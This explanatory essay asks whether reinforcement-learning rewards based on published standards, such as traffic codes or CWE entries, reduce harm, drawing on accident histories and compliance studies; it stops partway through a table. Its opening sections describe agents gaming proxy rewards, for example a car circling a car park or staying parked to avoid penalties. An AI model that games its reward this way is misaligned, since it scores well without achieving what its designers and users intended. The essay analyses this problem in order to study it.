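# Rewards based on codified standards: what past accidents teach, and when the lesson survives training

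## What a standard-based reward is and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that brought high rewards more likely. Developers have to decide how to compute the reward, and most tasks outside games have no obvious formula. One proposal is to base the formula on a text that already describes acceptable behaviour, such as a traffic code for a self-driving car or a published list of known software weaknesses for a program that writes code. A reward computed from compliance with such a text is a standard-based reward. Proponents hope it will go wrong less often than a reward that developers invent and adjust themselves.

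### A car that earns points

Suppose the agent is the controller of a car. At each moment the car is in some state (its position, its speed, the traffic around it), the controller acts, and a new state follows. A policy is a rule that links states to actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the rewards along a trip add up to its return, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ, and that training aims to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G]. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on the result. In one of their examples, if the reward counts progress but ignores passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

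The car's developers want it to carry people promptly and safely without hurting anyone outside it, along with much else that would take pages to list. The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not the reward measures it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that no designer can codify this objective exactly, which seems hard to dispute for driving. The agent therefore trains on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective.

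If a reward uses progress as its proxy and gives one point per metre driven, a car that travels ten kilometres to the station earns 10,000 points. A car that circles an empty car park all day earns more. This is gaming, which means scoring well on a proxy without achieving what it stands for. An agent can do this without cunning, although the word suggests it. Knox and colleagues complain that the usual terms for gaming unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

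Suppose the developers now award points only for metres that bring the car nearer to the station, and deduct 1,000 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway still ends with 4,000 points, while a car that never leaves its parking space ends with none, so training favours driving and crashing over staying parked. To choose a better deduction, Knox and colleagues suggest finding the level of risk at which the reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. The two are equal when 10,000p + (5,000 − F)(1 − p) = 0, where p is the share of trips that succeed and F is the deduction. A deduction of 15,000 points sets that level at one crash in every two trips. Setting it at one crash in 100,000 trips requires a deduction of about a billion points. Few developers would choose that figure by intuition, and a deduction that large can also backfire during training, because an unskilled car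 may learn that its best option is never to move.

Developers choose a reward's terms and weights, train the agent, watch how it behaves, then adjust them and train again until they are satisfied. The result is a hand-tuned reward.

Designers can instead reward the car for obeying a published rule. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that steer and brake for themselves within a lane. Its original version requires a moving car to stay at least d = v × t metres behind the vehicle ahead in the same lane, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and t is a time gap from a table. The gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, so a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres back.

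Turning this following-distance rule into a reward takes about one line of code, and there are at least two ways to write it. If the car loses a point for every second it spends too close, it can obey the rule and get the best possible score by staying parked. If it gains a point for every second it spends behind another vehicle at the proper distance, its best policy also obeys the rule, but consists of following a slow lorry for as long as possible, regardless of where the lorry is going.

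### The parts of a clause

A codified standard is a published set of requirements that a body other than the developer maintains and revises, with stated conditions for compliance. Each requirement is a clause. Standards organisations define a standard more narrowly. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, follows an international guide in defining it as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A traffic code fits that definition poorly because much of it is legislation, but a reward can be based on it just as well.

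People speak of "the rule" as if it were one thing. In fact a clause has a purpose, a text, a threshold or test method, and a checker, and a reward can match one of these while missing the others. Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official guidance for road users in Great Britain, shows all four:

- The purpose is that a driver can stop without hitting the vehicle in front.
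- The text asks drivers to leave enough space to pull up safely if that vehicle suddenly slows or stops.
- The threshold is a number of seconds: at least two on fast roads, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice.
- The checker is the program, model or person that decides whether behaviour satisfies the clause. On a British road this means the police and, if matters go that far, a court.

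The point at which a rule's penalties start can differ from what its text and purpose require. *Safety distance*, on the Austrian government's public information site oesterreich.gv.at, describes a rule with the same purpose as Rule 126 and much the same text. But the licence penalties on the page start only when the gap falls to 0.4 seconds, or about 14 metres at 130 km/h. If a developer used the penalty table to set the reward's threshold, the car could follow half a second behind the next one at motorway speed without losing any reward.

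A formula can also leave out exceptions stated in the text around it. Under UN Regulation No 157, a car may temporarily fall below the minimum distance if another vehicle cuts in, and it should then restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking. A reward that contains only the minimum-distance formula, d = v × t, penalises the car for every second of the shortfall. Training would then push the car towards the harsh braking it is supposed to avoid.

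Standards bodies treat a requirement and the test for meeting it as separate items. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), includes a note that a technical specification should indicate, where appropriate, a procedure for determining whether a product meets its requirements. Under UN Regulation No 157, the manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance to a technical service (an organisation that examines vehicles before approval), partly through an inspection of the safety approach and partly through set tests. Neither procedure could score every action of an agent in training, so the developer has to supply a checker that can, and often a threshold too. For example, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from Highway Code rules and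 describes its equations as the framework's own numerical interpretation of the provisions.

### Means, ends and legal force

A prescriptive clause requires a specific means. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, gives the example of a duty to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. A performance clause requires a result and leaves the means open. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* adds a second distinction, between commands that target a single contributor to a problem and those that target the problem as a whole. The broadest commands are general duties, such as a duty to avoid causing harm. UN Regulation No 157 comes close to a general duty in its clause forbidding collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

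The distinction between means and ends is blurred in practice. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, cites a court's remark that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring the vehicle to have lights. Similarly, a rule on following distance looks like a performance clause when compared with a rule about brake components, since it doesn't specify how the car must keep its distance, but looks like a prescription when compared with the clause on collisions.

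This matters for a reward because the clauses that are easiest to compute tend to be furthest from the intended objective. A program can measure a gap in metres, but deciding whether a collision was foreseeable and preventable takes judgement, and a fairly good driver has few collisions to judge. Developers will therefore be tempted to use prescriptive clauses, which go against the usual advice on reward design. Knox and colleagues summarise that advice, from two standard textbooks, as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They use the term reward shaping for rewarding behaviour that merely tends to help, and one of their examples is a reward for greater distance from other vehicles. On that view, a reward for following distance is ordinary shaping, even if a public authority drafted the rule behind it.

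Codified rules also differ in legal force. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) follows international trade law in reserving "standard" for voluntary documents and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. The Highway Code mixes legal duties with advice. According to its *Introduction*, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark legal requirements, and anyone who breaks one commits an offence. Breaking a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, but a court may take it as evidence of liability. Rule 126, on following distance, is a "should" rule. Rule 144 is a "MUST NOT" rule against driving without due care and attention, and police can pursue a tailgater for careless driving.

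A reward doesn't reflect this distinction unless the developer adds it as a weight, and a weight lets the agent violate an obligation whenever doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. OpenAI's remedy is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises until the car meets it. Developers can use a standard in training the same way, by setting a limit on violations. The agent would still be learning to satisfy a checker, so gaming remains possible.

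### The argument

The case for standard-based rewards runs as follows.

1. Standards contain knowledge of past failures.
2. Outsiders can check them.
3. They drift less than hand-tuned rewards.
4. These virtues make a reward more faithful to the intended objective.

Rule 126 shows why the first premise is attractive. A developer who had never thought about ice would learn from it that the gap may need to be ten times as long. The international guide behind the Electropedia entry similarly notes that standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This note is an instruction to the people who write standards, so it does not show how often they follow it or how much of the experience concerned accidents.

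Anyone with the clause and a log of the car's speeds and distances can check whether the car complied. If a developer published a hand-tuned reward, outsiders could repeat the arithmetic too, but a critic who thought lane position should have a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have no independent document to cite. The standard's advantage is smaller when the developer writes the threshold and the checker, because then only the text of the clause comes from a public source.

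Reward drift, in the third premise, means that a designer changes a reward over successive revisions although the intended objective has not changed. Trial-and-error tuning encourages drift because each revision responds to whatever the latest trained agent did. Knox and colleagues object that this alters the problem to suit a candidate solution, and that the tuned reward may fit only the conditions in which the designer tested it. They exempt revisions that follow from a better understanding of the task, and these should not count as drift. Standards also change. A June 2022 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, extended UN Regulation No 157 to goods vehicles and clarified the term "detectable collision". But a developer cannot amend the regulation at will after a bad training run.

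The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which does not follow from the other three. The parked car's reward could come from a rule that was based on the lessons of decades of crashes, that any outsider could verify and that nobody had changed for years, and the car would still be useless as transport. Getting to the fourth premise requires some reason to think that behaviour which scores well on the standard will also be what the designers wanted, even after training has optimised heavily for high scores.

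### The objection, and the rival

The main objection to this step is that a standard is itself a proxy, so an agent can game it like any other. Under Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues quote, a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it ordinarily moves with the thing people care about, but pressure to raise the measure rewards every way of raising it, including ways that don't improve that thing. People respond to such pressure too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. Rule 146 of the Highway Code seems to reflect a similar worry about drivers, since it includes the advice "do not treat speed limits as a target".

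Traffic rules are perhaps especially likely to be incomplete as rewards, because they were written for people. A human driver already wants to arrive, gets bored behind a lorry and would rather not be hurt, so a rule about following distance can leave all of that out. An agent trained from scratch on the rule alone has none of these motives.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. For example, under a proxy that only deducts points, a parked car outscores a competent driver who once gets too close for five seconds, even though the driver does better on the true reward. The test is strict because one such pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Whether hacking happens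 in practice therefore depends largely on optimisation strength, meaning how far training or selection moves behaviour from its starting point in pursuit of the reward. A car that first learned to drive by imitating people, and was then trained only lightly on the following-distance rule, might never learn to stay parked.

The objection is sound, but hand-tuned rewards are proxies too, and the claim is that standards make better ones. Neither an example of an agent gaming a traffic code nor a list of the code's virtues can settle that claim. Testing it requires comparing the two kinds of reward at similar optimisation strength with a held-out check, which is a test of the intended objective that developers use neither to train nor to select the system. Even that comparison will seldom be clean, because a developer who takes ten clauses from a standard still has to decide how much weight to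 give each one, and may well set the weights by trial and error.

Hand-tuning also lets designers fix loopholes as they find them, an advantage that the argument for standard-based rewards tends to omit. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst loopholes rarely remain after hand-tuning, because a designer who sees the car driving in circles will change the reward. A developer who has promised to follow a published standard gives up the freedom to make such changes, and may have to leave a known loophole open until the standards body closes it.

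## How lessons from accidents become clauses in a standard

Pilots often say their rules are "written in blood". AVweb's column *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* repeats the phrase and adds that deaths usually come before the rules. In 1958, three mid-air collisions over the United States preceded reforms to air traffic control. The argument for standard-based rewards begins with a similar claim, that standards contain knowledge of past failures. Where that claim holds, a developer who rewards compliance with a clause benefits from the lesson of an accident without having the accident itself.

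On the usual account, a lesson reaches a standard in seven steps. An incident happens, someone investigates it, the investigator identifies a cause and recommends a change, a committee drafts a clause, an authority adopts it, and later committees revise it. The lesson can change or disappear at any step. Some clauses start at the drafting step, without an incident to prompt them.

### Boats for everyone on board

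The lifeboat rule is a good one to trace because the British inquiry into the loss of the Titanic in 1912 printed so much of the paperwork. According to *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, under an Act of 1855 no emigrant ship had to carry boats for more than 216 people. In 1886 three officials at the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, pointed out that a ship with 1,200 people on board could therefore leave nearly 1,000 of them without a place. A year later a parliamentary committee recommended that passenger ships carry enough boats and other equipment for everyone on board, at least in moderate weather. Parliament passed an Act in 1888, and in 1894 the Board issued a table that set the minimum number of boats by the ship's tonnage.

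The last row of that table covered ships of "10,000 and upwards" tons. Every ship in that row needed 16 boats with a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet. Emigrant ships needed three-quarters more volume, or 9,625 cubic feet, which was room for 962 people at ten cubic feet each. The largest emigrant ship at the time, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and could legally carry 3,547 people. Its boats had room for 1,178, which was more than the law required, but 2,201 people were on board when it sank.

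The Board had already begun to revise the table. In April 1911, after questions in Parliament, it asked an advisory committee how to extend the table to ships of 50,000 tons. The committee doubted whether ships could carry more davits, the cranes that lower the boats. Its proposal, reprinted in the inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, would have let a ship of the Titanic's size sail with boats for 830 people if it had approved watertight compartments and a wireless set. The Board suggested in reply that the committee had been thinking of ships already built, and asked it to reconsider. The letter is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the Titanic sank, although the inquiry accepted that officials had started preparing it earlier.

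The inquiry reported in July. In its *Recommendations*, it said the number of lifeboat and raft places should depend on how many people a ship would carry, regardless of its watertight compartments. It wanted enough places for everyone unless the Board judged this impracticable. It also called for an international conference.

The Board published new rules in September. Hansard (1912) records that a spokesman for the shipowners attacked them in the House of Commons a month later. He accepted that the disaster had changed matters, but objected to a fixed scale of heavy lifeboats beside the davits. He argued that their weight on the top deck would make some ships unstable, and that others could carry them only with so much ballast that they would run at a loss. He wanted the Board to follow its advisory committee, which favoured keeping tonnage as the basis for boats at the davits and adding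 other boats or rafts for everyone else aboard. The stability objection deserved consideration, since an unstable ship could capsize. But shipowners, who would pay for the clause, were also helping to decide what it should require. They held nine of the committee's 28 seats, as many as all the people who worked aboard ships, from captains to pilots. Insurers held six, and the people who designed and built ships held four.

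The international conference opened in London in November 1913. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* counts more than 100 representatives, who divided the work among six committees, including one on life-saving appliances. The trade journal Marine Review (1914) reported the resulting principle that a ship must never have more people on board than its lifeboats and pontoon rafts could hold.

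Thirteen countries signed, but war broke out before the convention could take effect. *Surviving disaster* (2000), a history by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that now oversees the treaty, traces the clause through later versions of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS). (It misquotes the 1914 principle by leaving out the word "greater", so the sentence no longer makes sense.) The 1960 version required lifeboats on each side of the ship for half the people on board, plus rafts for another quarter. Amendments to that version needed the consent of two-thirds of the member states, and as membership grew, updates risked going out of date before they became law. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object. That version remains in force with amendments, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety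 of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

The lifeboat clause in IMO's *Resolution MSC.47(66)* (1996) keeps the 1960 proportions. It allows rafts to replace some lifeboats, provided that the lifeboats on each side still hold 37.5% of those on board. Ships on short international voyages that meet a special standard for watertight subdivision need lifeboats for only 30%, with rafts for the rest. Everyone still has a place, but the clause partly restores a practice the 1912 inquiry wanted to end, that of allowing fewer lifeboats on ships with better watertight compartments. States then write the treaty, SOLAS, into their own law. The UK government's *MSN 1676 A2*, a technical notice to the shipping industry, describes how British regulations of 2020 incorporate the SOLAS requirements on what ships must carry.

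Officials already knew in 1886 that lifeboats could not hold everyone aboard, so the reasoning behind this clause predates the Titanic. The sinking changed beliefs about how likely a modern liner was to need its boats at all. The shipowners' spokesman conceded that until 1912 people had widely thought such ships unsinkable. The sinking also gave the recommendation enough political force to survive drafting, which it had lacked 25 years earlier.

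### What a clean record can show

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had not changed the table. His first reason was the casualty record. He considered the Atlantic trade the safest mode of travel in the world and thought it wrong to impose regulations on it "as long as the record was a clean one". He also cited stronger ships, agreed routes that avoided ice, wireless telegraphy, the difficulty of handling more than 16 boats, and owners who already exceeded the minimum. Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw much force in this explanation but held that it did not justify the delay.

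A clean record proves less than Chalmers thought. Suppose that a hazard strikes with probability p on each exposure, and that exposures are independent. The chance of escaping it once is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping it n times running is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hazard has therefore appeared at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each exposure, the chance that it appears at least once in a million exposures is only 63%. With probability p per exposure, the chance that it never appears in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% likely to see the hazard, this has to fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999, or about three million. When p is small, the number of exposures needed for 95% is close to 3 ÷ p.

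British ships made well over a quarter of a million voyages a year, according to the shipowners' spokesman. At 250,000 a year, the merchant fleet would make three million voyages in 12 years, so its records could be expected to include even some one-in-a-million hazards. Large Atlantic liners were a small part of that fleet. As an illustration, if each liner crossing carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic sinking, there would be an 82% chance of no such sinking in 2,000 crossings. It would take about 30,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This calculation also treats the risk per crossing as constant, although ships had more than tripled in size since the Board wrote the table.

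Oil Spill Response's *Lessons Learned*, an article from an industry body, points out that near misses without injury or damage often go uninvestigated, so not every incident produces a lesson. If only one occurrence in three leads to a recorded finding, the effective probability drops to p ÷ 3, and the three million exposures become nine million. The rarity of these incidents also makes a finished clause hard to evaluate. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that regulators may learn little from incident trends about rules that aim to prevent catastrophes.

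Studies of organisations suggest that Chalmers was relying on the weaker kind of experience, past success. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that orbital launch organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines. Airlines whose past errors had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, though the benefit was mainly confined to specialist carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes lead people to look beyond easy answers such as blaming the pilot. Both studies measured learning by firms, and firms can learn a great deal that is never written into a published standard.

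### A function that nobody should call

Lessons about software can reach a standard through fewer documents. In 1988 the Internet Worm became one of the first programs to spread itself across the internet. According to GitHub's *Use of dangerous function*, the documentation for an automated code check, one of the weaknesses the worm exploited was gets(), a C function that reads a line of input.

The function gets() has no way to limit how much it reads. If a programmer sets aside space in memory for a 24-character user name and calls gets() to fill it, a longer name runs past the end of the space and overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker who controls the input can use this to interfere with the program.

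The corresponding clause is *CWE-242*, "Use of Inherently Dangerous Function", which covers functions that no programmer can use safely, with gets() as the leading example. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software and hardware flaw maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The CWE describes flaws but doesn't forbid them, so an entry becomes a requirement only when a developer or customer asks for code without the flaw.

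MITRE's change log dates the entry to July 2006, 18 years after the worm. The entry came from *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a classification of coding errors that Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw had presented the year before. The entry's first title was "Dangerous Functions". The log lists more than 20 revisions up to April 2026, but most concern examples, references and links to other entries. MITRE changed the description in 2009 and 2023.

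The entry doesn't mention the worm. The only example it gives from real software is a file-transfer program that called gets() and, on some systems, ran with full administrator rights. The documents therefore show researchers sorting known errors into types and a list-keeper adopting the result, rather than an investigation of the 1988 attack leading to a recommendation and then to a clause. The researchers probably knew something about the worm, since it was famous, but the entry would look the same if they hadn't.

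This gap matters less than it would for a lifeboat rule, because the case against gets() doesn't depend on counting accidents. Anyone who reads its code can see that it never checks the length of its input. The clause is also unusually easy to check. MITRE suggests searching the source code for the names of dangerous functions, and GitHub's check flags every call to gets() and links it to CWE-242. Few other entries are likely to be this easy to check, because most flaws depend on how a programmer uses a function, not on whether its name appears.

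### Rules that came before the accidents

France had precise rules for steam boilers in 1823, before any boiler had exploded there. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the historian Fressoz explains that the interior minister decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes after learning of explosions in England and the United States. Industrialists protested, and the Academy of Sciences devised a safety standard as a compromise. France could move early partly because it had only about 200 steam engines, while Britain had thousands of boilers that a new rule would have had to outlaw or unfairly exempt.

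The Academy's commission proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and two metal plates that would melt at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. An official circular of 1828 added a formula for the minimum thickness of the boiler wall:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3,

where d is the boiler's diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. With t in millimetres and d in centimetres, a boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed a wall of 10.2 mm. A wider boiler or a higher pressure puts more stress on the wall, which is why both appear in the formula. The academicians behind the French rules trusted applied mathematics and had no practical experience of safety valves. They also allowed for ignorance and wear with a safety factor of ten, twice what a leading British association of boiler users later recommended.

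The rule that put the second valve out of reach shows how the third step of the route, the causal finding, can go wrong. The commission assumed that workers were the main cause of explosions. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to apply the rules strictly, because nobody could check whether the second valve had stuck if it was locked away. A steam-engine manual of 1830 blamed most accidents on poor maintenance. Later investigations did little to settle the argument. French mining engineers, whose job was to inspect the boilers, tended to blame workers after an explosion, while British insurers, who wanted owners to buy policies, argued that owners were responsible. A clause can therefore be based on an explanation that is wrong but convenient for the investigator.

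Britain had no regulations for industrial boilers until 1902. From 1859, private insurers inspected them, typically five times a year and once from the inside, compared with one external visit by the French engineers. Insurers looked for corrosion, proposed repairs and set premiums mainly by the boiler's age. At one company, 17 shillings of the annual charge paid for inspection and three for insurance. Much of what Britain learned from burst boilers therefore ended up in inspection routines and price lists rather than in statutes.

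In the 1860s the two countries had similar records, with about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. British boilers under insurers' inspection had about two. For 1882–92, Fressoz gives these rates per 10,000 boilers:

| Country | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The figures can't show which approach was better. Nobody kept an official count of British boilers, and owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. France abolished its thickness rule and annual state inspections in 1865, under pressure from industrialists, so the later figures don't reflect the original standard. But the figures do give us less reason to assume that the country with the detailed clauses had learned more from accidents. American boilers had no safety standards outside steamships,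 but they also often ran in remote sawmills with poor machinery and little supervision, so the lack of clauses doesn't fully explain the high American rate.

Compromise can also determine which hazards a standard allows to remain. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the world's largest gasometer, a tank for storing gas, in the middle of Paris. Neighbours wanted it gone, but removing it would have meant paying the owner heavy compensation, so the government instead required monitoring devices, guide rods and non-combustible materials. These measures made gasometers safer, but they also made it legal to build very large ones in cities across France. A later reader might reasonably have taken the rules as evidence that a gasometer of that size was safe near homes, although they reflected only what the government could afford to require.

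Cost can delay a safety rule even when nobody disputes the lesson behind it. Airlines resisted flight recorders because of the expense, and crews saw them as a way to spy on the cockpit, until further fatal accidents led authorities to require them. The benefits of double hulls for oil tankers were clear in the 1990s, but European states began phasing out single hulls only after the Erika broke up off France in 1999. They chose a long timetable to avoid a rush for new ships, then shortened it when the Prestige sank in much the same way less than three years later. Oil Spill Response, the source for both stories, has an interest in how the public sees its industry, but its account here is hardly flattering.

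### Finding the reason behind a clause

Readers can seldom tell where a clause came from by its text alone, so they have to check related documents. The dates are the easiest place to start. If a clause is older than the accident people associate with it, the knowledge must have come from somewhere else. If it is newer, the accident may have taught the lesson or, as with the lifeboats, prompted people to act on one they already knew. Readers can usually tell which from an inquiry report, a draft or a record of the committee's debates.

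Another useful test is whether the clause would have made a difference to the accident. The 1912 recommendations pass because they would have given everyone on the Titanic a place in a boat or raft, though no guarantee of getting into it. The advisory committee's 1911 proposal covered the same subject and came from experienced people, but it would have permitted fewer places than the ship actually had. A reader who compared only the topics of the two texts would have thought they contained the same knowledge.

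Thresholds need checking separately, because even when an accident prompted a clause, the number in it may have been negotiated. The 1996 lifeboat clause gives no reason for its minimum of 37.5% on each side. The figure could come from evacuation trials, the space on a typical deck or the most that some delegation would accept. By contrast, IMO explains that large cargo ships must be able to launch lifeboats while moving at up to five knots because ships had grown and could take much longer to stop in an emergency. That clause was a response to a change in technology rather than to an accident, which is no reason to trust it less.

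When nobody records the reason for a clause, later readers have to guess it, and they can guess wrong. SOLAS requires passenger ships to be able to launch their fully loaded survival craft within 30 minutes of the signal to abandon ship. Some people have taken this to mean that ships must stay afloat for 30 minutes after an accident, which no rule could guarantee. Knowing the reason also helps readers see when a clause is out of date. Ending the table at "10,000 and upwards" made sense to officials who knew that the largest emigrant ship measured 13,000 tons, but that row stayed the last one after larger ships were built.

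Documenting the reason for a safety measure helps preserve the measure only if people keep consulting the record. After two tanker disasters in the 1990s, an official review recommended stationing four emergency towing vessels around the British coast. Spending cuts reduced the fleet to one in 2011. After a collision in the English Channel five years later, accident investigators recommended that the coastguard reconsider whether a towing vessel was needed there.

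Developers who build a reward from a standard face this problem too. If they know that a minimum wall thickness allows for years of corrosion, they can check whether a new material corrodes at the same rate and adjust the reward if it doesn't. With only the number, they can still reward compliance, but they can't tell whether a small shortfall is harmless or fatal, so they have no good basis for deciding how much to reduce the reward.

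## Whether complying with such standards reduces harm

If standards contain real knowledge of past failures, people who comply with them should suffer less harm than people who don't. This is difficult to show because harm often falls for other reasons. A factory that buys safer machines will have fewer accidents, whether or not a new rule arrives in the same year. A good study therefore needs a comparison group that shares in the general progress but is not subject to the standard. The simplest calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

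effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁),

where A is the rate of harm under the standard, B is the rate in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If deaths fall from ten to six under a rule and from ten to seven elsewhere, the rule gets credit for one death fewer, not four. The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount.

### Houses in fires and hurricanes

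In 1991 a firestorm in the Oakland Hills in California killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion of damage. The state responded by requiring Class A roofs on new houses in areas with a high wildfire hazard from 1997. These roofs are made of material that can hold a burning brand a foot square in a strong wind for 90 minutes without igniting. In 2008 California added requirements for walls, windows and decks, and for a fine mesh over vents to keep out embers.

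Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records of 55,408 single-family homes in the path of 112 wildfires in five western states. The fires destroyed 39% of the homes. The economists compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, because these houses faced almost identical conditions. A house from 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one from 1990, a relative reduction of 40%.

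Newer houses might survive better for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Baylis and Boomhower looked at places without a wildfire code in California and four other states. Newer houses there did only slightly better than old ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. Subtracting that difference leaves an effect of about 13 points where the state set the rules itself, and 12 points where local governments could choose whether to adopt them. The code also helped people who had not complied with it. A house built before the code raised the risk to a neighbour less than ten metres away by two or three points, while one built after it added almost nothing.

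The study's main weakness is that the areas without a code contained few houses, so it could have missed a modest improvement there. Baylis and Boomhower also inferred which rules applied from where and when each house was built, without checking whether the builder had followed them. Even so, the study is unusually good evidence that a standard written after a disaster reduced later harm. The journal version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), keeps the main conclusions.

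The 13-point figure is the average effect of the rule, which is smaller than the effect of the protective measures it requires. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that about a third of owners would take those measures even without the rule, so it changed only the other two-thirds of houses. Dividing 13.1 by 0.67 gives a benefit of about 19.5 points for a house that would otherwise have lacked the measures.

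Florida also adopted a strict statewide building code in 2001, after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction in 1992. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved $6 for every extra dollar of building cost. The researchers' Brink News article, *Building for Disaster*, gives a lower figure of 53% less damage for houses that met the code.

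The comparison group in Florida is older houses in the same state, which tend to have older roofs, so a study has to separate the effect of the code from the effect of wear. The insurance data also covered whole postcode areas, so Simmons and colleagues couldn't compare neighbours on one street. An earlier study by an insurance industry institute looked at a single storm, Hurricane Charley in 2004. According to *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, it found that owners of houses built after 1996 made 60% fewer claims, and that their claims were 42% smaller. Together these figures imply that the loss per house was 23% of the loss on older houses (0.40 × 0.58). But Baylis and Boomhower note that academic studies of hurricane codes conflict, and one of those studies, which also examined Charley, sampled only several hundred homes. The code probably reduces damage,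 but the evidence for any particular percentage is weaker.

### Locks on machines

Many factory workers have lost fingers or died because a colleague switched on a machine they were repairing. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, issued a rule called lockout/tagout. The person doing the repair locks the power switch in the off position and keeps the key. Where employers use tags, a label on the switch warns others not to touch it. Employers must also write procedures and train their staff.

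In *Regulations at Work*, a chapter for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Feldman (2011) called the lockout/tagout rule "remarkably successful" and wrote that related deaths had fallen by 30 to 55%, depending on the industry. The figures come from OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), which took them from two trade unions. The car workers' union believed that the death rate had fallen by 30% a year between 1989 and 1997. The steelworkers' union had recorded a fall of 55% over seven years at ten steel producers.

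Feldman's range therefore combines an annual figure with a seven-year total. A rate that fell 30% a year would be down to 6% of its original level after eight years, whereas a fall of 55% over seven years is about 11% a year. OSHA had already mixed the two kinds of figure in the 20 to 55% range in its own summary.

Neither figure is enough to measure the rule's effect. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* that the car workers' data covered only the years after the rule. The steel data gave these deaths only as a share of all deaths, so that share could change because other kinds of accident became more or less common.

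Feldman also cites a study of Maine sawmills that compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were a third as likely to work at a mill with a lockout programme. OSHA warned that this did not establish a direct link, which Feldman does not mention. Mills with such a programme may well be more careful in other ways.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues set out to measure the rule's effect properly, using American death records from 1980 to 2001. The rule applied to manufacturing but not to construction, so machinery deaths in construction served as one comparison group. Deaths in manufacturing from other causes served as another. The death rates changed as follows, on average, each year:

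| Type of death | 1980–89 | 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% |
| Machinery, construction | −1.08% | −4.53% |
| Other causes, manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% |

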